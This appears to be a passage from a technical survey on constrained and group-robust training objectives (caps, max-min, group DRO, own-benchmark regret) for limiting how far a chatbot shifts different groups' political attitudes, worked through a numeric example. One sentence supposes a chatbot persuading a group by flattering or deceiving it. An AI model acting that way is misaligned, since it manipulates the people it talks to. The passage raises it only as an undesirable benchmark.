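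Attitude scales with fixed endpoints satisfy the first condition. A model that persuades nobody satisfies the second for any cap above zero, provided the starting model gives unpersuasive replies some probability. The second condition fails if the cap is exactly zero in both directions, because that leaves no slack. Floors can be impossible to meet. For example, no mixture of the three styles moves both groups five points, so the multipliers would keep growing if each group had a five-point floor.

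The proof relies on mixing policies. If a fair coin toss before each conversation chooses between the best policy for one set of caps and the best policy for another, each group's mean shift and the total effect are halfway between their values under the two policies. The best total effect under caps halfway between the two sets must be at least that high, so relaxing the caps brings diminishing returns. Each multiplier is the slope of the best total effect with respect to its group's cap, which is why the multipliers work as penalties per unit of shift well beyond the example.

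This argument can fail if a cap has to hold under a range of assumptions about how users react. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the constraint must hold for every transition probability in a range. The original problem and its dual have different values unless the range contains only one probability. A designer who wanted a cap to hold under every plausible model of a long conversation could face the same gap.

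Neural networks weaken the guarantee in other ways. Averaging the internal weights of two networks does not average their behaviour, so the coin toss between two policies may have no exact equivalent in one network. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most

(B₀ + B Σ_g λ_g) ε / (1 − γ).

Here ε measures how closely the network can imitate any policy, B₀ and B bound the main reward and the constraint rewards, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The multipliers come from a slightly tightened version of the problem. When they are large, the network's limitations can widen the gap more, so the guarantee is weaker for caps that sacrifice more of the main reward. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, likewise finds that the gap depends mainly on what the network can represent.

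A large network may make ε small, but the multiplier method also needs training to find a nearly optimal policy for each set of multipliers. The problem is not concave in the network's parameters, so training can stop at a suboptimal policy. For this kind of problem, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee only that their methods approach a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters bring no first-order improvement. Calculating the multipliers in advance doesn't avoid this difficulty. As Li and colleagues point out, that shortcut assumes the exact formula for π_λ, which a trained network may not match. The finished model could then exceed a cap even with the correct multipliers.

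### Caps that hold only on average over training

The right multiplier does not always produce the right policy. At λ_A = 0.3, styles 1 and 2 tie, so constant use of style 1 scores as well as the mixture even though it moves A eight points. Without a KL penalty, the alternating updates switch between the two. With a step size of 0.01, and with ties going to style 1, training settles into this cycle:

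| λ_A | Style with the highest score | Shift in A | Change in λ_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 8 | +0.03 |
| 0.33 | 2 | 4 | −0.01 |
| 0.32 | 2 | 4 | −0.01 |
| 0.31 | 2 | 4 | −0.01 |

Group A's shift averages exactly five points over the cycle, but one in four policies produces a shift of eight points. If training stops at one of those policies, the released model exceeds the cap by three points.

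*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021) reports the same behaviour in a simple monitoring task, where an agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. At the correct multipliers, every policy scored the same, and the algorithm switched between always staying in a region and always leaving it. This switching met the requirements on average over time, although neither policy met them alone.

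One solution is to keep updating the multipliers after training and give the policy their current values as an input. A chatbot company that did this would have to keep measuring attitudes in each group, and its chatbot would be more persuasive in some weeks than in others. Choosing at random among the policies from training would also meet the caps on average, but the company would have to store many versions of the model.

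*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual sum of violations hides the problem, because negative values cancel positive ones. In the cycle above, the violations are +3, −1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. Müller and colleagues count only the positive values, which gives a total of 3. They prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, a modified algorithm can keep this total growing more slowly than the number of training rounds.

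Their modification rewards variety in the policy's actions and shrinks the multipliers slightly at every update. Because of the shrinking, each multiplier λ_g settles where the group's shift slightly exceeds its cap, by τ λ_g, where τ is the strength of the shrinking. With τ = 0.1 and λ_A = 0.3, the excess would be 0.03 points.

The KL penalty also helps, because it leaves a single best policy for each set of multipliers. Huang and colleagues prove that minimizing the dual function then converges if the constraints are not redundant and the calculation uses the exact best policy. Updating the policy and the multipliers together in small steps can still make them circle the solution. Li and colleagues counter this with updates that anticipate the next gradient. They prove that the final policy converges in the idealized problem, and that a neural network ends up within some distance of the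 solution, which depends on estimation error and the network's limitations.

A fixed charge avoids multiplier updates altogether. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, penalize only the positive part of the mean's violation. Applied to the example, the objective becomes

total effect − κ max(0, Δ_A − 5).

Any κ above 0.3 makes the mixture of styles 1 and 2 the single best policy, because the penalty for exceeding the cap is then larger than the reward gained. The designer has to set κ high enough without knowing this threshold in advance, and training still has to find the best policy. Setting κ above the threshold removes the cancellation between successive policies, but the cap still limits only a group's mean.

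### Large shifts behind a small mean

A policy can meet a cap on the mean while some conversations far exceed it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their illustration, two responses have costs of −10 and +5, so the average meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. In the capped example, a quarter of A's conversations move people eight points on average and the rest move them four.

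Training can also produce a policy that meets a cap by moving members of the same group in opposite directions. Suppose A's cap is again two points, and we add a response that moves B four points in the intended direction but A three points the other way. The best policy now uses style 2 in five-sevenths of conversations and the new response in the rest. B moves four points in every conversation, while A's mean shift is (5 × 4 − 2 × 3) / 7 = 2. The policy meets the cap by turning some of A's members against the other party. Even the two-sided cap allows this, because it limits only the mean.

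Peng and colleagues' answer is to penalize the positive part of each response's violation, so that a response below the limit cannot make up for one above it. With caps in both directions, the penalty for group g would be

max(0, |d_g(y)| − c_g).

In the three-style example with a cap of five, style 1 moves A eight points and style 3 moves B six, so only style 2 avoids the penalty. A large enough penalty makes the model always use style 2, which lowers the total effect from 4.3 to 4.0. In their training runs, this kind of penalty reduced unsafe responses in a model that already met the limit on average.

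Under the stricter rule, the multiplier can rise during training but never fall, because the average of the positive parts is never below zero. For the same reason, no policy satisfies the constraint strictly, so Slater's condition fails. With a KL penalty, the best policy at any finite multiplier gives some probability to every response the starting model can produce, so a small violation remains and the multiplier keeps rising.

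Even this penalty averages over people, because d_g(y) is the mean shift among members of group g who receive response y, so opposite shifts can cancel. Wachi and colleagues list stricter constraints, such as limiting the probability of a bad outcome or ruling it out entirely. A similar rule here might limit the share of each group that moves more than ten points in either direction.

That share is harder to measure than a mean because an experiment shows each person's attitude either with or without the chatbot conversation, but not both. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited experimental data generally cannot identify how many people a change makes worse off. If half of a control group feels warm towards the other party, compared with 55% of those who talk to a chatbot, the share of people whom the chatbot turned from warm to cold could be anything from zero to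 45%. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, show that researchers can sometimes infer from the data that a treatment harms many people even when its average effect in a subgroup is positive, given mild assumptions about how a person's two possible outcomes are related.

Ratings from before the conversation help because they let a designer compare people who started with the same rating. Kallus shows that dividing people more finely by observable characteristics narrows the range of possible answers. A designer could therefore cap smaller groups, such as strong and weak supporters of each party, with a multiplier for each. Opposite shifts could then cancel only within those smaller groups, but each mean would be estimated from fewer people. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) extends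 the Lagrangian approach to very many overlapping groups. Its constraints apply to a probability distribution over policies, so any one policy drawn from it could still exceed a group's cap.

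## Max-min and group-robust objectives

A cap restrains the group that moves most. A max-min objective looks at the other end and scores a policy only by the shift of the group that moves least:

maximize over policies π: min_g Δ_g.

In the running example, style 1 moves group A by 8 points and group B by 1, style 2 moves both by 4, and style 3 moves A by 1 and B by 6. The smaller shifts are 1, 4 and 1, so style 2 is the max-min choice. Mixing in some of style 1 would reduce B's shift below 4 points, and mixing in some of style 3 would reduce A's below 4. The best mixture of styles 1 and 3 alone does slightly worse than style 2, moving both groups by 3.9 points.

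### A game over group weights

A minimum is awkward to train on because the group that determines it can change from one moment to the next. The usual way round this is to imagine an opponent who puts a weight q_g on each group. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. The model then tries to maximize the weighted average that the opponent tries to minimize:

max over π, min over q: Σ_g q_g Δ_g.

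The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the least-moved group, so the value of the game equals the max-min value. For any fixed weights q_g, the model has an ordinary reward, Σ_g q_g d_g(y), where d_g(y) is the mean shift that response y causes in group g. With a KL penalty, the best policy has the same formula as under caps, with q_g replacing p_g − λ_g.

In the example, if A's weight is q, style 1 scores 1 + 7q, style 2 scores 4 and style 3 scores 6 − 5q. Style 2 beats style 3 when q is above 0.4 and beats style 1 when q is below 3/7 (about 0.43), so the right weight for A is between those values. A plain average would give A a weight of 0.6, its share of users.

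A cap of exactly four points on A would lead to the same policy. Its multiplier can be anywhere from 0.3 to one-third. Over that range, A's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.27, while B's stays at 0.4. When the weights are rescaled to sum to one, A's is again between 0.40 and 0.43.

Suitable weights exist here because the model can mix styles. Suppose it had to use one style throughout, and style 2 moved each group only three points. Style 2 would still have the best minimum, but it would beat style 1 only if A's weight were below 0.29 and style 3 only if A's weight were above 0.6, so no fixed weights would select it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) gives a similar counterexample for models whose losses are not convex, a class that includes neural networks.

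### How group DRO updates the weights

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) learns the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size η. When the goal is a large shift, the sign flips:

q_g ← q_g exp(−η Δ̂_g), then divide every weight by their sum.

Here Δ̂_g is the current estimate of the group's shift. The more a group moves, the more of its weight it loses.

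With η = 0.05, the weights start at the user shares, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Style 1 has the highest weighted score and moves A by 8 points and B by 1. A's weight becomes 0.6 × exp(−0.4) = 0.402, and B's becomes 0.4 × exp(−0.05) = 0.380. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.514 and 0.486. Style 1 still scores highest, so the second round repeats the calculation with these new weights.

| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Best style | Shifts in A and B |
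|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1 | 8 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.486 | 1 | 8 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.573 | 2 | 4 and 4 |

After two updates, A's weight is in the range where style 2 is the best choice. Both groups then move equally, so the weights stop changing. A step size of 0.2 would have overshot this range, dropping A's weight to 0.27 after one round and making style 3 the best choice.

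An earlier version of group DRO trained on the worst group at each step. In the example, training the model fully for one group each round would make it alternate between style 1 and style 3 and never reach style 2. Sagawa and colleagues found this approach unstable in some settings, and they attribute the stability of their own method to updating the group weights gradually. For convex problems, they prove that the worst-group loss of the model averaged over all rounds approaches the best possible value, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The guarantee does not cover the last round's model, so a final policy can miss a max-min target much as it can miss a cap.

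### From welfare theory to preference training

Max-min is much older than these algorithms. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests into one decision, has an egalitarian rule that maximizes the smallest utility anyone receives. Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula because they worried that the mix of groups might change after training, and a model with a low loss in its worst group has a low loss under every mix.

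Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO for classification. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, where only 56 of 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. With a strong penalty on large network weights, ordinary training classified 21.3% of the worst group correctly, while group DRO classified 84.6% correctly. Without such regularization, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so there was little error left to correct by reweighting the groups.

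Two papers applied the idea to preference training in 2024. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) took the egalitarian rule from the economist Amartya Sen, learned a separate reward model for each group, and trained on whichever group currently scored lowest. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead used gradual weights like those in the table. In the later *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), there are no named groups, and the opponent picks a rival policy and the least favourable preference probabilities near the estimated ones.

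### Why max-min sets no ceiling

In classification and preference training, a better score for a group means that its members get fewer errors or replies they like more. But if an attitude shift is an intrusion instead of a benefit, the least-moved group is not the worst off, so the egalitarian argument for max-min fails.

Max-min also cannot penalize a group's movement, because its weights are never negative. At most, it can ignore that movement by giving the group zero weight. Suppose the model finds a fourth style that moves A by 12 points and B by 7. Its smaller shift is 7, compared with 4 for style 2, so max-min uses style 4 all the time. B now moves least, so it gets all the weight. A's shift adds nothing to the objective, but A still moves 12 points, which is seven over a five-point cap.

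Unlike a plain average, a max-min objective protects against backlash. If the model can give neutral replies that move nobody, the max-min value is at least zero, so the chosen policy cannot push any group's mean in the wrong direction.

### Combining max-min with caps, floors and gap limits

Adding caps to a max-min goal takes one extra variable, z, which stands for the smallest shift:

maximize z, subject to z ≤ Δ_g ≤ c_g for every group g.

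The weight on group g in the reward becomes q_g − λ_g, which can again turn negative. Training updates q_g with the multiplicative rule and λ_g with the additive rule for caps.

With all four styles available and a cap of five points on each group, one solution uses style 2 in 60% of conversations and styles 3 and 4 in 20% each. Both groups then move five points on average, although a fifth of A's conversations still use the style that moves A by 12 points. Without style 4, the capped max-min policy always uses style 2, and neither cap binds. Maximizing the plain average under the caps would have moved A by 5 points and B by 3.25.

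*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* describes a problem in which every group must receive at least α, and notes that making α the objective gives the max-min problem. The max-min value is the highest floor that all groups can meet. With the first three styles, this value is four points, which is why a five-point floor was impossible. A designer could find this value first, set a floor somewhat below it, and maximize the total effect. With a floor of 3.5 points and a cap of 5, the model would use style 1 in a sixth of conversations and style 2 in the rest, moving A by 4.7 points and B by 3.5.

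A gap limit behaves differently because it can be met by moving a group less. The table applies three rules to the four styles.

| Rule | Shift in A | Shift in B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 12 | 7 |
| Highest total effect with no gap allowed | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Max-min with caps of five points | 5 | 5 |

The paper on intersectional fairness cites as an advantage of max-min that every group does at least as well as under any policy that equalizes rewards. In the table, max-min likewise moves both groups further than the equal policy does. Someone worried about political influence would see the same rows as an argument for the gap limit, which reduces A's movement by 5.5 points and B's by only half a point. But both groups still move more than five points under the gap limit, so it cannot replace the caps.

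### Groups with little room to move

Raw max-min works poorly when one group cannot move far whatever the model does. Suppose support for a policy starts at 40 out of 100 in group A and 97 in group B, so B can rise by at most three points. If one set of arguments moves A by 10 points and B by 2, and another moves each group by 3, max-min always selects the second set, giving up seven points of movement in A to gain one in B.

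A milder version of this appeared in the large UK persuasion experiments, where people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved much further than the average participant. A party whose members mostly agree already would tend to be the group that moves least, so a max-min objective would focus training on them.

The common remedy compares each group with the best it could achieve. Write Δ_g* for the largest mean shift that any allowed policy could cause in group g. The own-benchmark objective minimizes the largest shortfall:

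minimize over π: max_g (Δ_g* − Δ_g).

In the example, the benchmarks are 10 for A and 3 for B. The best policy uses the first set of arguments in seven-eighths of conversations, which moves A by 9.1 points and B by 2.1, so each group falls 0.9 points short of its benchmark. Dividing each group's shift by its benchmark, instead of subtracting, gives B more protection, because one point is a third of the most B can be moved. The best policy then moves A by 7.7 points and B by 2.3, or 77% of each group's benchmark.

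*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) uses the subtracted form for medical predictions, where some patients have had less informative tests than others. Written in terms of shifts, its update multiplies a group's weight by exp(η(Δ_g* − Δ̂_g)). Subtracting a benchmark matters only when the weights depend on the scores. With a plain average, it changes every policy's score by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

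Much of the case for judging each group against its own benchmark is that noisy groups can dominate a worst-case objective. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example in which one guess, either 0.3 or 0.6, must serve as the estimate of two quantities' means. One quantity is always 0.1, and the other is a coin toss between 0 and 1. Worst-case training picks 0.6, because the coin toss has the larger squared error under either guess and 0.6 is slightly closer to its mean of 0.5. But 0.3 is clearly better when each quantity's error is compared with the lowest error available for that quantity. Its largest excess error is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) raises the same concern about predicting treatment effects,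 where a few noisy sites can dominate the worst case.

This argument applies only partly to attitude change. Noisy answers raise a group's squared error but do not lower its true mean shift, so with enough respondents, noise alone cannot make a group look hard to move. With few respondents, noise can cause max-min to select the wrong group as the one with the smallest shift. Limited room on the scale is the closer parallel, as is anything else that restricts persuasion, such as beliefs that are already accurate.

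*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) made a similar change for language models, with many possible reward functions in place of groups of people. Training against the worst possible reward reached a peak score of 0.79 on a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. Training against the largest shortfall from the best policy under the same reward reached 1.43, compared with 1.27 for a standard method. This supports the idea that raw worst cases can be too pessimistic, but it doesn't test fairness between groups.

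### What an own benchmark requires

Nobody knows Δ_g* in advance. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) identifies this as the main difficulty of such objectives. The direct solution is to train a separate policy for each group and measure how far it shifts that group's attitudes, which requires another experiment with a control condition. Even in classification, where measurement is easy, *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports that an alternative method ran almost twice as fast because it avoided these extra training runs.

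Only the differences between benchmarks affect the weights, so an error shared by all of them does no harm, but an error in one group's benchmark can undo the remedy. In the policy-support example, if the designer set B's benchmark at 10 instead of 3, B would always seem to fall at least seven points short, and the best policy would again use only the second set of arguments.

Small groups are the most exposed to errors in the benchmarks. Konti and colleagues lower each benchmark by a margin for uncertainty, so that an error is less likely to hide a group's shortfall. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin cut the estimated best loss from 0.237 to 0.027, a level the model was unlikely to reach. In that experiment, their method had a larger worst-group excess loss than the simpler alternatives, and they cite the unreliable benchmarks as a likely reason.

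A benchmark can also come from an option that nobody would want. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models, one of which sets the first group's benchmark because it is perfect for that group, but is terrible for the second. The own-benchmark rule then rejects a well-balanced model for one that is slightly better for the first group and far worse for the second, with a loss of 0.9 instead of 0.4. Raw max-min picks the balanced model. With attitude change, the extreme option might be a chatbot that persuades one group by flattering or deceiving it, and every honest policy would then seem to underserve that group by comparison.

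Measuring each group against its own benchmark, the best shift possible for that group, doesn't cap the shifts either. In the original three-style example, the benchmarks are 8 points for A and 6 for B. Minimizing the largest shortfall moves A by 5.1 points and B by 3.1, which puts A above a five-point cap that raw max-min would have respected. The designer could also calculate the benchmarks under the caps. Each group can reach five points on its own, so the benchmarks would be equal and the rule would return to style 2. The benchmarks would differ only if some group could not reach its cap, which is the case they are meant for.

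All these objectives trade one group's shift against another's, but this trade-off largely disappears if the model can answer each group differently. Ramesh and colleagues show that when the prompt includes the group, the ideal policy under their max-min objective is the same as under the ordinary one. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group's welfare with what it would get from the single policy best for that group, even when groups overlap. They note that training on the worst group's loss can leave other groups far from their own best. Their method requires knowing users' groups both in training and in use. A group-aware chatbot that shifted every group's attitudes as far as it could would satisfy the average, max-min and own-benchmark objectives at once, and only a cap would limit the shift.

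## What the rules cost in total effect

Caps, gap limits and max-min objectives can all lower the total effect, because they can exclude or pass over the policy with the highest average effect across users. The table shows the losses in the running example, leaving out the KL penalty. In that example, the three styles move group A (60% of users) by 8, 4 and 1 points and group B (40%) by 1, 4 and 6.

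| Policy | Rule | Shift in A | Shift in B | Total effect | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | None | 8 | 1 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 | – |
| Common | Caps of 5 | 5 | 3.25 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3.25 = 4.3 | 17% |
| Common | Gap limit of 1 | 4.57 | 3.57 | 0.6 × 4.57 + 0.4 × 3.57 = 4.17 | 20% |
| Common | Max-min | 4 | 4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.0 | 23% |
| Group-aware | None | 8 | 6 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 | – |
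| Group-aware | Caps of 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.0 | 31% |
| Group-aware | Gap limit of 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6 | 8% |
| Group-aware | Max-min | 8 | 6 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 | 0% |

Under the gap limit, the common policy uses style 1 in a seventh of conversations and style 2 in the rest, because style 1 moves A seven points further than it moves B. The group-aware policy meets the caps by mixing styles 1 and 2 for A and styles 2 and 3 for B. Several group-aware policies reach the max-min value of six points, and the table shows the one with the highest total effect.

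The last column shows the price of fairness, the share of the best possible total that a rule gives up. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) credits this measure to a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) pairs it with a price of efficiency, the percentage by which the worst-off party falls short of the max-min value. With a common policy, the plain average moves B by one point when four were possible, so its price of efficiency is 75%. Caps of five reduce that to 19%, and the gap limit to 11%.

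Not knowing the user's group reduces a common policy's total effect more than any of these rules does. Without any rule, its best total is 2.0 points below that of a group-aware policy. Max-min, the rule that reduces a common policy's total the most, lowers it by 1.2 points. Under caps of five, knowing the group adds only 0.7 points, so a company under caps has less to gain from working out its users' politics.

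### Why the same cap can be cheap or expensive

With a common policy, the cost of tightening A's cap depends on how much further the replacement style moves B. If B gains r points for each point that A loses, the multiplier is

λ_A = p_A − r p_B.

In the example, r is 0.75, which gives the earlier multiplier of 0.3. If r were 1.5, the cap would not reduce the total effect. If r were zero, each point of tightening would reduce the total effect by 0.6 points, or by more if the replacement also moved B less.

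As the caps tighten and good replacements run out, the total effect falls faster. Suppose the model also has a neutral style that shifts nobody's attitude, and the designer lowers both caps together. As they fall from eight points to four, the total effect falls from 5.2 to 4.0, or 0.3 for each point. Below four points, both caps bind and the total effect equals the cap, so each further point of tightening lowers the total effect by a full point.

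If every style moves both groups equally, separate caps act as one overall cap, set by the tighter of the two. With caps of 5 and 7 points, neither group can move more than 5. Gap limits and max-min don't reduce the total effect in this case, because the policy with the highest average already moves the groups equally. If all groups always moved together, by the 9.4-point average of the large UK persuasion experiments, caps of 5 points would remove 4.4 points, or 47% of the effect.

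A group-aware policy cannot make up for a cap in this way either, because its replies to A's members do not affect B. Each cap reduces the total effect by the group's share of users times the shift it removes. In the example, the total reduction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the common policy.

### Raising a minimum for every group

Floors have a similar cost, which *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, by Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, examines in a small simulation. An agent moves between states, each belonging to one or more groups, and the reward it earns in a state goes to all of that state's groups. Write V_g for the reward that group g collects over a run and V_tot for the total reward. The problem is to

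maximize V_tot, subject to V_g ≥ α for every group g.

Each floor has a multiplier, which here adds to the group's weight, so a reward that goes only to group g is weighted by 1 + λ_g. Training is a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator examines the mixture of the learner's policies so far and puts a fixed weight on the group furthest below its floor. If every group meets its floor, it adds no weight. The learner then finds the best policy for the average of the regulator's past weights. This method is guaranteed to reach the solution only in the limit, and it can be extremely slow in the worst case.

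Eaton and colleagues tested a minimum reward, or floor, for each group on a network built so that new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. The agent starts at a random node and, at each step, follows a link or stays where it is. Nodes with one or two outgoing links form the first group and give a reward of 0.1 per step, those with three form the second and give 0.2, and the rest form the third and give 0.3. Without a floor, the best policy goes quickly to a node with five links and stays there, for an average reward of at most 0.3 per step. With a floor of 0.04 per step, all three groups reached the minimum after a few rounds of training. The agent then spread its visits almost evenly across the nodes, except that it spent extra time at the only node in the second group.

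As the floor rose, the total reward fell, and the groups' rewards converged until they were equal. The payments make it possible to estimate the loss. If we ignore travel time, a floor of f requires the agent to spend a share f/0.1 of its time in the first group and f/0.2 in the second, leaving 1 − 15f for the third. The total reward per step is then

f + f + 0.3 (1 − 15f) = 0.3 − 2.5f.

With a floor of 0.04, the total effect is 0.20, a third less than without a floor. The highest floor that all three groups can meet is about 0.055, which gives a total of about 0.16, 45% less than without a floor.

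The loss is this large because the agent has to divide its time among the groups, and a step in one group adds nothing for the others. A persuasive reply, by contrast, can move both groups at once, as style 2 does, so floors on attitude change could cause a much smaller loss.

### Other measured trade-offs

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied floors on each person's welfare using 2,387 annotators' choices between language-model replies. They estimated each annotator's preferences and calculated how much each would gain or lose under different models compared with random choice. The model with the highest average welfare left some annotators worse off than random choice would. Floors limited this harm, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose.

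A few people whose floors were binding accounted for this loss. The same could happen with caps, so a designer should check whether one group's multiplier is much larger than the others'. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that each further rise in the floors reduces welfare by at least as much as the one before, which matches the pattern for caps in the example. They calculated their welfare figures from fitted preferences and did not train a language model under the floors.

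Other experiments found little or no loss. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), which studies learning one-step decisions from past data, reports smaller gaps between groups and similar overall reward compared with training without limits. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), training language models with extra weight on bad outcomes improved their results on the most severe unsafe prompts without reducing their general preference scores. However, that experiment defined the worst case over prompts, and a model could improve on its worst prompts while still serving one group of people badly.

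*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* used pairs of simulated robots as stand-ins for social groups. Its method limited the gap between them on two tasks at once. In six experiments, it reduced the largest gap by 17% to 58% compared with a method that alternated the limit between the tasks, without much loss of average reward. Both methods limited the gap, so the comparison does not measure how much average reward is lost by adding a limit.

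The loss in total effect may be smaller when there are more options. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites earlier work on dividing items among people, in which a max-min division came close to the highest possible total when there were more items than people. This result needs restrictive assumptions, but a similar effect is plausible in persuasion, because a model with many styles is more likely to have one that moves the slower group without moving the faster group much less.

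A designer can also choose a compromise between the average and max-min. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied whose preferences to label by asking humans when AI has to label the rest. They prove that maximizing average label quality can leave one group with almost none, even when the same budget could have served that group fully and met the other group's minimum. Their alternative is to maximize a weighted sum of u^ρ / ρ, where u is the quality of one person's labels. Setting ρ to 1 gives the plain average, very negative values approach max-min, and at zero log u replaces u^ρ / ρ.

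In the running example, applying the logarithm to the group shifts moves A by 5.6 points and B by 2.8, for a total effect of 4.48. Setting ρ to −1 moves them by 4.8 and 3.4 points, for a total of 4.24. Both totals are higher than under max-min, but the logarithm still moves A past a five-point cap.

In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the average gain was still large when training gave priority to a chosen group and to people with poor labels. With human labels for a fifth of the comparisons, training achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought.

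Small groups may receive less of the benefit that the reduction in total effect was meant to provide. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the 2024 method MaxMin-RLHF served a simulated minority 12% worse when the minority made up 1% of the population instead of 20%. Safety margins for such groups would reduce the total effect further.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means meeting a gap limit by moving the faster group less without helping the slower one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticizes many fairness methods for doing this. In its example, a cancer-screening system misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first improve detection for Black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. To close the remaining gap, they would have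 to make the system miss more cancers among white patients, which would help nobody.

In 2023, researchers ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each case, the software narrowed the gap partly by improving results for the worse-off group and partly by lowering them for the better-off group. Methods that equalize results while keeping as much accuracy as possible tend to do this, because changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least.

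The group-aware policy in the table has the same problem. The gap limit reduces A's shift from 8 points to 7, while B's stays at 6. A common policy can do worse. If it can choose only between style 1 and a neutral style that moves nobody, a gap limit of one point restricts style 1 to at most a seventh of conversations. A's shift then falls from 8 points to 1.14, and B's falls from 1 to 0.14.

Max-min and floors avoid this because neither rewards moving a group less. With these two styles, max-min always uses style 1. For the group-aware policy, both max-min and a floor of 3.5 points allow shifts of 8 and 6. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly propose a minimum acceptable level for each group.

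With all three original styles and a common policy, however, a floor of 3.57 points leads to the same mixture as the gap limit of one, because the only way to move B more is to move A less. Replacing the gap limit with a floor changes the result only when reducing A's shift does not help B.

### Whether less persuasion is a loss

The objection to levelling down is strongest where better performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine. Most of the experiments above also measured things people want, such as replies they prefer, so a lower total was a loss. Attitude change may not be valuable in itself, and if it is an intrusion, the lower totals in the table are a benefit.

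The cost of a cap therefore depends on what a point of movement is worth in each group. Write v_A and v_B for these values. Compared with no rule, caps of five reduce A's shift by 3 points and increase B's by 2.25 under a common policy. The loss is

0.6 × 3 × v_A − 0.4 × 2.25 × v_B = 1.8 v_A − 0.9 v_B.

If both values are one, this is the 0.9-point loss in the table. The caps produce a gain if a point of shift in group A is worth less than half as much as a point in group B, or if a point does equal harm in both groups.

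The value of a point may also fall as a group moves further. If movement beyond five points has no value, the uncapped policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 points, while the capped policy is worth 4.3. A cap might also remove some persuasion that depended on false claims.

However, this argument does not justify every cap. A designer who thinks attitude change is worthless should stop rewarding it instead of capping it. If the model were rewarded only for being helpful, the caps would lower its reward by making it less helpful rather than less persuasive.

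A designer who rewards attitude change but also caps it treats it as good only up to a point. The multiplier measures how much total effect is lost to the cap at the margin, and the designer has to decide whether the cap is worth that loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choices like their welfare floors concentrate power in whoever makes them, and leave open who that should be.

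## What training experiments show about the methods

Researchers have used multipliers, fixed penalties and worst-group weights to train language models, driving systems and small simulated agents. Most of the scores came from a program or another model, so these experiments mainly test the optimization rather than the measurement of attitudes.

### Multipliers in driving and arithmetic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for training language models. The model writes several replies to one prompt, and training normalizes each reply's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. "Group" here means the set of replies to one prompt, not a group of people.

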